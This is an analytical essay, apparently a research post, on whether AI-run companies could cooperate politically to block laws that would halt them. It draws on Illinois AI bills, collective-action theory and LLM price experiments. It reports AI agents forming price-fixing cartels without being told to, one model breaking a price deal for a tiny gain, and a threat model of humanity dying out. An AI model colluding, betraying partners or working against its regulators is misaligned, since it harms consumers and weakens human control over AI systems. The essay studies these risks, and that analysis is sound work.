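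Some owners would oppose even a law without exemptions. A company with a big lead might expect to win the race, and a national law wouldn't bind its foreign rivals, as in Critch's story 1c. An AI might also oppose the law by mistake if nobody had told it that its owners cared about anything besides profit.

### AI developers on opposite sides

Companies often want different rules, even when they sell similar products. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI developers from liability for some catastrophes. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the bill covered cases in which AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers who acted intentionally or recklessly would not have been protected. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported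 another, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and created a system for reporting incidents. The industry's super PACs were just as divided in the midterms.

The two companies were on the same side a month later. According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said some people had mistaken its silence on that part of the bill for an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill backed by AI safety organisations. Capitol News Illinois reports that an Anthropic lobbyist also told a Senate committee that the company supported it. The bill became law in July, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

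This is a real case of rivals accepting a rule that binds them both, as we would expect from the table. But it is a weak test, because audits are a small burden on a large developer compared with a rule that slowed its work. Both companies also had other reasons to agree. OpenAI wanted state laws that could lead to a national standard, and experts had harshly criticised the liability shield, which one called "pretty indefensible". People at both companies could read that criticism and worry about their reputation. An automated company would have no executives to feel embarrassed, but it might respond in the same way if its customers cared.

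In a production web, companies would also disagree because they trade with one another. A higher metal price helps a mining company and hurts the robot manufacturer that buys the metal. They would take opposite sides on a mining tax, as gas-burning and coal-burning electricity companies often did on the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

### What could unite them?

An order to halt all automated companies would threaten both the miner and the manufacturer, but less drastic proposals could unite them too. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people must obey minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, whereas AI systems carry few such costs. Every automated company would have an interest in keeping those costs low, whatever it produced.

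Critch expected AI-run companies to bargain successfully over simple goals, such as producing more, but not over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano doubted that they would cooperate so selectively. He argued that an American company that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose business to them, so competition would eliminate that kind of generosity. Lobbying against a halt is a better example for Critch than sharing methods, because it helps every company at once. A company that joins in gives its rivals no advantage over itself, except whatever they save by not contributing.

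When American businesses united behind a position, they tended to lose unless the public was on their side, according to the political scientist Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000). Smith studied lawmaking from the 1950s to the 1990s, using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business was united. Companies unite over broad questions such as tax rates and pollution, which also attract the most press coverage and divide the parties most clearly. Voters hear about these issues, so legislators have more reason to follow public opinion. Smith thought business could still gain by changing public opinion, for example by funding think tanks.

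A proposal to shut down much of the economy would certainly be in the news, so Smith's findings suggest that the companies' unity would matter less than what voters thought of them. That would help the companies if most people depended on them. Smith's method can't count laws that nobody proposed because business was sure to fight them. His study also covers a period when people ran every company and did nearly all the work, so politicians could punish an industry without losing the ability to feed the country.

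Governments could also avoid uniting the companies. A law that limited only the factories that used the most water would give every other company a reason not to oppose it, and those that wanted the water might support it.

### Who pays for the campaign?

Companies that agree on a goal still have to split the cost of lobbying for it. Suppose 1,000 automated companies would each gain $1 million if a proposed rule failed. A $100 million campaign would be certain to defeat the rule, and a cheaper one would have a proportionally smaller chance. If the companies share the cost equally, each pays $100,000 and gains $1 million. But one company's $100,000 raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1,000 to that company. A company that considers only its own gain would therefore keep its money, as Olson would expect.

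The companies could solve this with a contract under which each pays its share only if all the others sign. If any company refused, the campaign would fail and that company would lose its own $1 million, so each would have reason to sign. People would find it hard to negotiate such a contract among 1,000 firms, but automated companies might do it in an afternoon. One of them could still refuse to sign without a discount.

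The companies might not need a contract if they all ran on the same model. A company's AI could reason that 999 copies of itself faced the same choice and would probably decide the same way. If it refused to pay, they would probably refuse too, so it would do better to pay. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It isn't clear that an AI working for one company would reason this way, particularly if the companies had given their AIs different instructions and information.

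### What happened when AI agents set prices

The closest experiments are about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two AI agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, tell either agent that its rival was a machine, or give the agents a way to talk to each other.

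The agents soon charged more than they would have in ordinary competition. With one set of instructions, their combined profit came close to what a single owner of both companies could have made. With another, which reminded the agents that a lower price usually brings more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. The main experiment used GPT-4, and the results held up with GPT-5.2.

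Economists explain such behaviour by comparing the gain from undercutting a rival with the cost of the price war that follows. Suppose a company earns 10 per round while both keep their prices high, 15 in the round when it undercuts, and 6 in every round of the price war afterwards. If it values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, it will keep its price high when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

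which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. A patient company cooperates and an impatient one doesn't.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model of this type to predict when AI sellers would stop cooperating, then tested the prediction with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to plan.

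| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent, one older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The companies in a production web might not need identical models to cooperate, since a larger and a smaller model cooperated almost as well as two of the same size, with the larger tending to lead and the smaller to follow. A shared model would not guarantee cooperation either. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a company sets up its agent can determine whether prices stay high. Agents that saw all their rivals' past prices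 and chose one price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of past results, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

AI agents that can talk to one another have made explicit deals. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which three AI buyers and three AI sellers could exchange messages. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

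These deals don't always last. Andon Labs later had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026).

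### From prices to politics

In some ways, companies can cooperate on prices more easily than on lobbying. A seller can see a rival's price and respond in the next round, but a company may never learn that another has quietly asked a senator for an exemption. Votes on major laws are also rare. If a company values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, it values money ten years away at about 60 per cent, just above the 56 per cent needed in the example. If the next big vote were 15 years away, the figure would fall to 46 per cent, and the threat of losing allies would no longer be enough to keep the company cooperating. Trade associations can shorten the wait by collecting dues every year and expelling members who don't pay.

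The number of companies is a more obvious problem. Silent cooperation failed with five sellers, and Critch's stories imply far more companies than that. But companies can cooperate openly when they lobby. Price-fixing is illegal, so sellers can't sign an enforceable agreement to do it. An agreement to lobby against a law is generally legal, so the companies could put it in writing, hire staff to run it and sue a member that broke it.

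No experiment has tested whether AI-run companies would form a political bloc. The price experiments show that current models can find a common interest without being told to, and that some will betray an ally for a very small gain. A researcher could learn more by giving AI-run companies in a simulated economy a choice between paying into a joint campaign and seeking exemptions for themselves.

### AI on the citizens' side

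Citizens could use the same tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) that AI tends to increase the power of whoever uses it, and that people can use it to strengthen democracy as well as to undermine it. In 2023, they warned that AI could help lobbyists find tiny changes to a law that would benefit one client and that no one else would notice. A campaign group could also use AI to read every amendment and look for such changes.

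Monitoring is the easiest of these tasks to make cheap. Members of Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress, far more than a small charity could read. If software could summarise each bill and check it against the charity's interests for 10 cents, checking them all would cost little more than $1,000. Schneier and Sanders describe a working example in California, where the non-profit news organisation CalMatters runs a database called Digital Democracy. It uses AI to transcribe legislative hearings and combines the transcripts with records of votes and campaign donations. It also suggests stories to reporters, for example when a legislator's vote looks unusual given their record.

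AI can also help large groups find out what they agree on. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, went online to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on one another's, and organisers used AI to summarise the results. When the AI engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, an AI version of him answered about 8,600 questions from voters. He lost, but the following year he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament as the leader of a new party that uses AI to gather and discuss policy ideas.

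A British service called Objector comes closer to lobbying. In November 2025 the Guardian reported that a couple in Kent had set it up after struggling to oppose a building project near their home. For £45, the service looked for grounds for objecting to a planning application and drafted a letter. Planning specialists worried that such tools would swamp local councils, and a lawyer said he had seen AI-written objections citing cases that didn't exist.

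Objector mainly helps people who already have a strong personal reason to object, such as those who live beside a planned building. Bowling Green's officials had asked for ideas, so residents didn't have to persuade them to listen. None of these examples shows scattered citizens using AI to defeat an organised industry over a national rule.

### Free riding, private data and scarce attention

AI makes it easier to take part in politics, but it doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. The all-or-nothing contract that might work for 1,000 companies would fail among 100 million citizens, because some would always refuse to sign. If the contract needed fewer signatures, such as ten million, each person could safely leave the signing to others.

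Most people aren't purely selfish, however, and many stay out of politics because following it takes too much time. An assistant with standing instructions could help them take part. A person might tell it to donate up to $20 a year to campaigns against rules that raise their bills, and to sign petitions that fit their views after checking with them. If a tenth of the 100 million people did this, they could raise as much as $200 million a year. This would work only if people bothered to set up the assistant and trusted it.

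That trust could be a problem when the subject is AI policy, because most people would be using an assistant made by a company with a stake in the outcome. A developer might also keep its best model to itself for a while. A somewhat weaker model could still serve citizens well, since checking whether an argument is sound is often easier than inventing it. But only the company may know how often its machines fail or how much water its factories use, and a better model won't help outsiders much without those records. Laws that force companies to publish such data could therefore do more for citizens than free access to the best AI.

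Officials' attention would still be scarce. A member of the House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents. If an assistant sent one thoughtful letter a year for each of them, the office would receive about 3,000 every working day. Staff would need AI to sort them. A constituent's letter would become one entry in a summary, while a lobbyist with a meeting would still get half an hour of the member's time. Governments are already testing such tools. In 2025 the British government used one called Consult to identify themes in more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported results close to those of its own officials.

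AI could also help officials judge lobbyists' claims. In the 2021 comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments with honest and very capable AI advisers would not let the production web happen. The advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were going to die along with everyone else. Those leaders already have the legal and physical power to stop companies, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would compete by loosening their control over AI until humanity died out. Another commenter pointed out that leaders might trust an AI system on a subject it handled badly because it had done well on others.

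If Shulman is right, even a very persuasive lobbying campaign might fail, because officials could check each claim with an adviser that had no stake in the answer. That would be harder if the government rented the adviser from a company it was trying to regulate. Officials could ask models from several developers the same question, or test an adviser on past disputes where the facts later came out.
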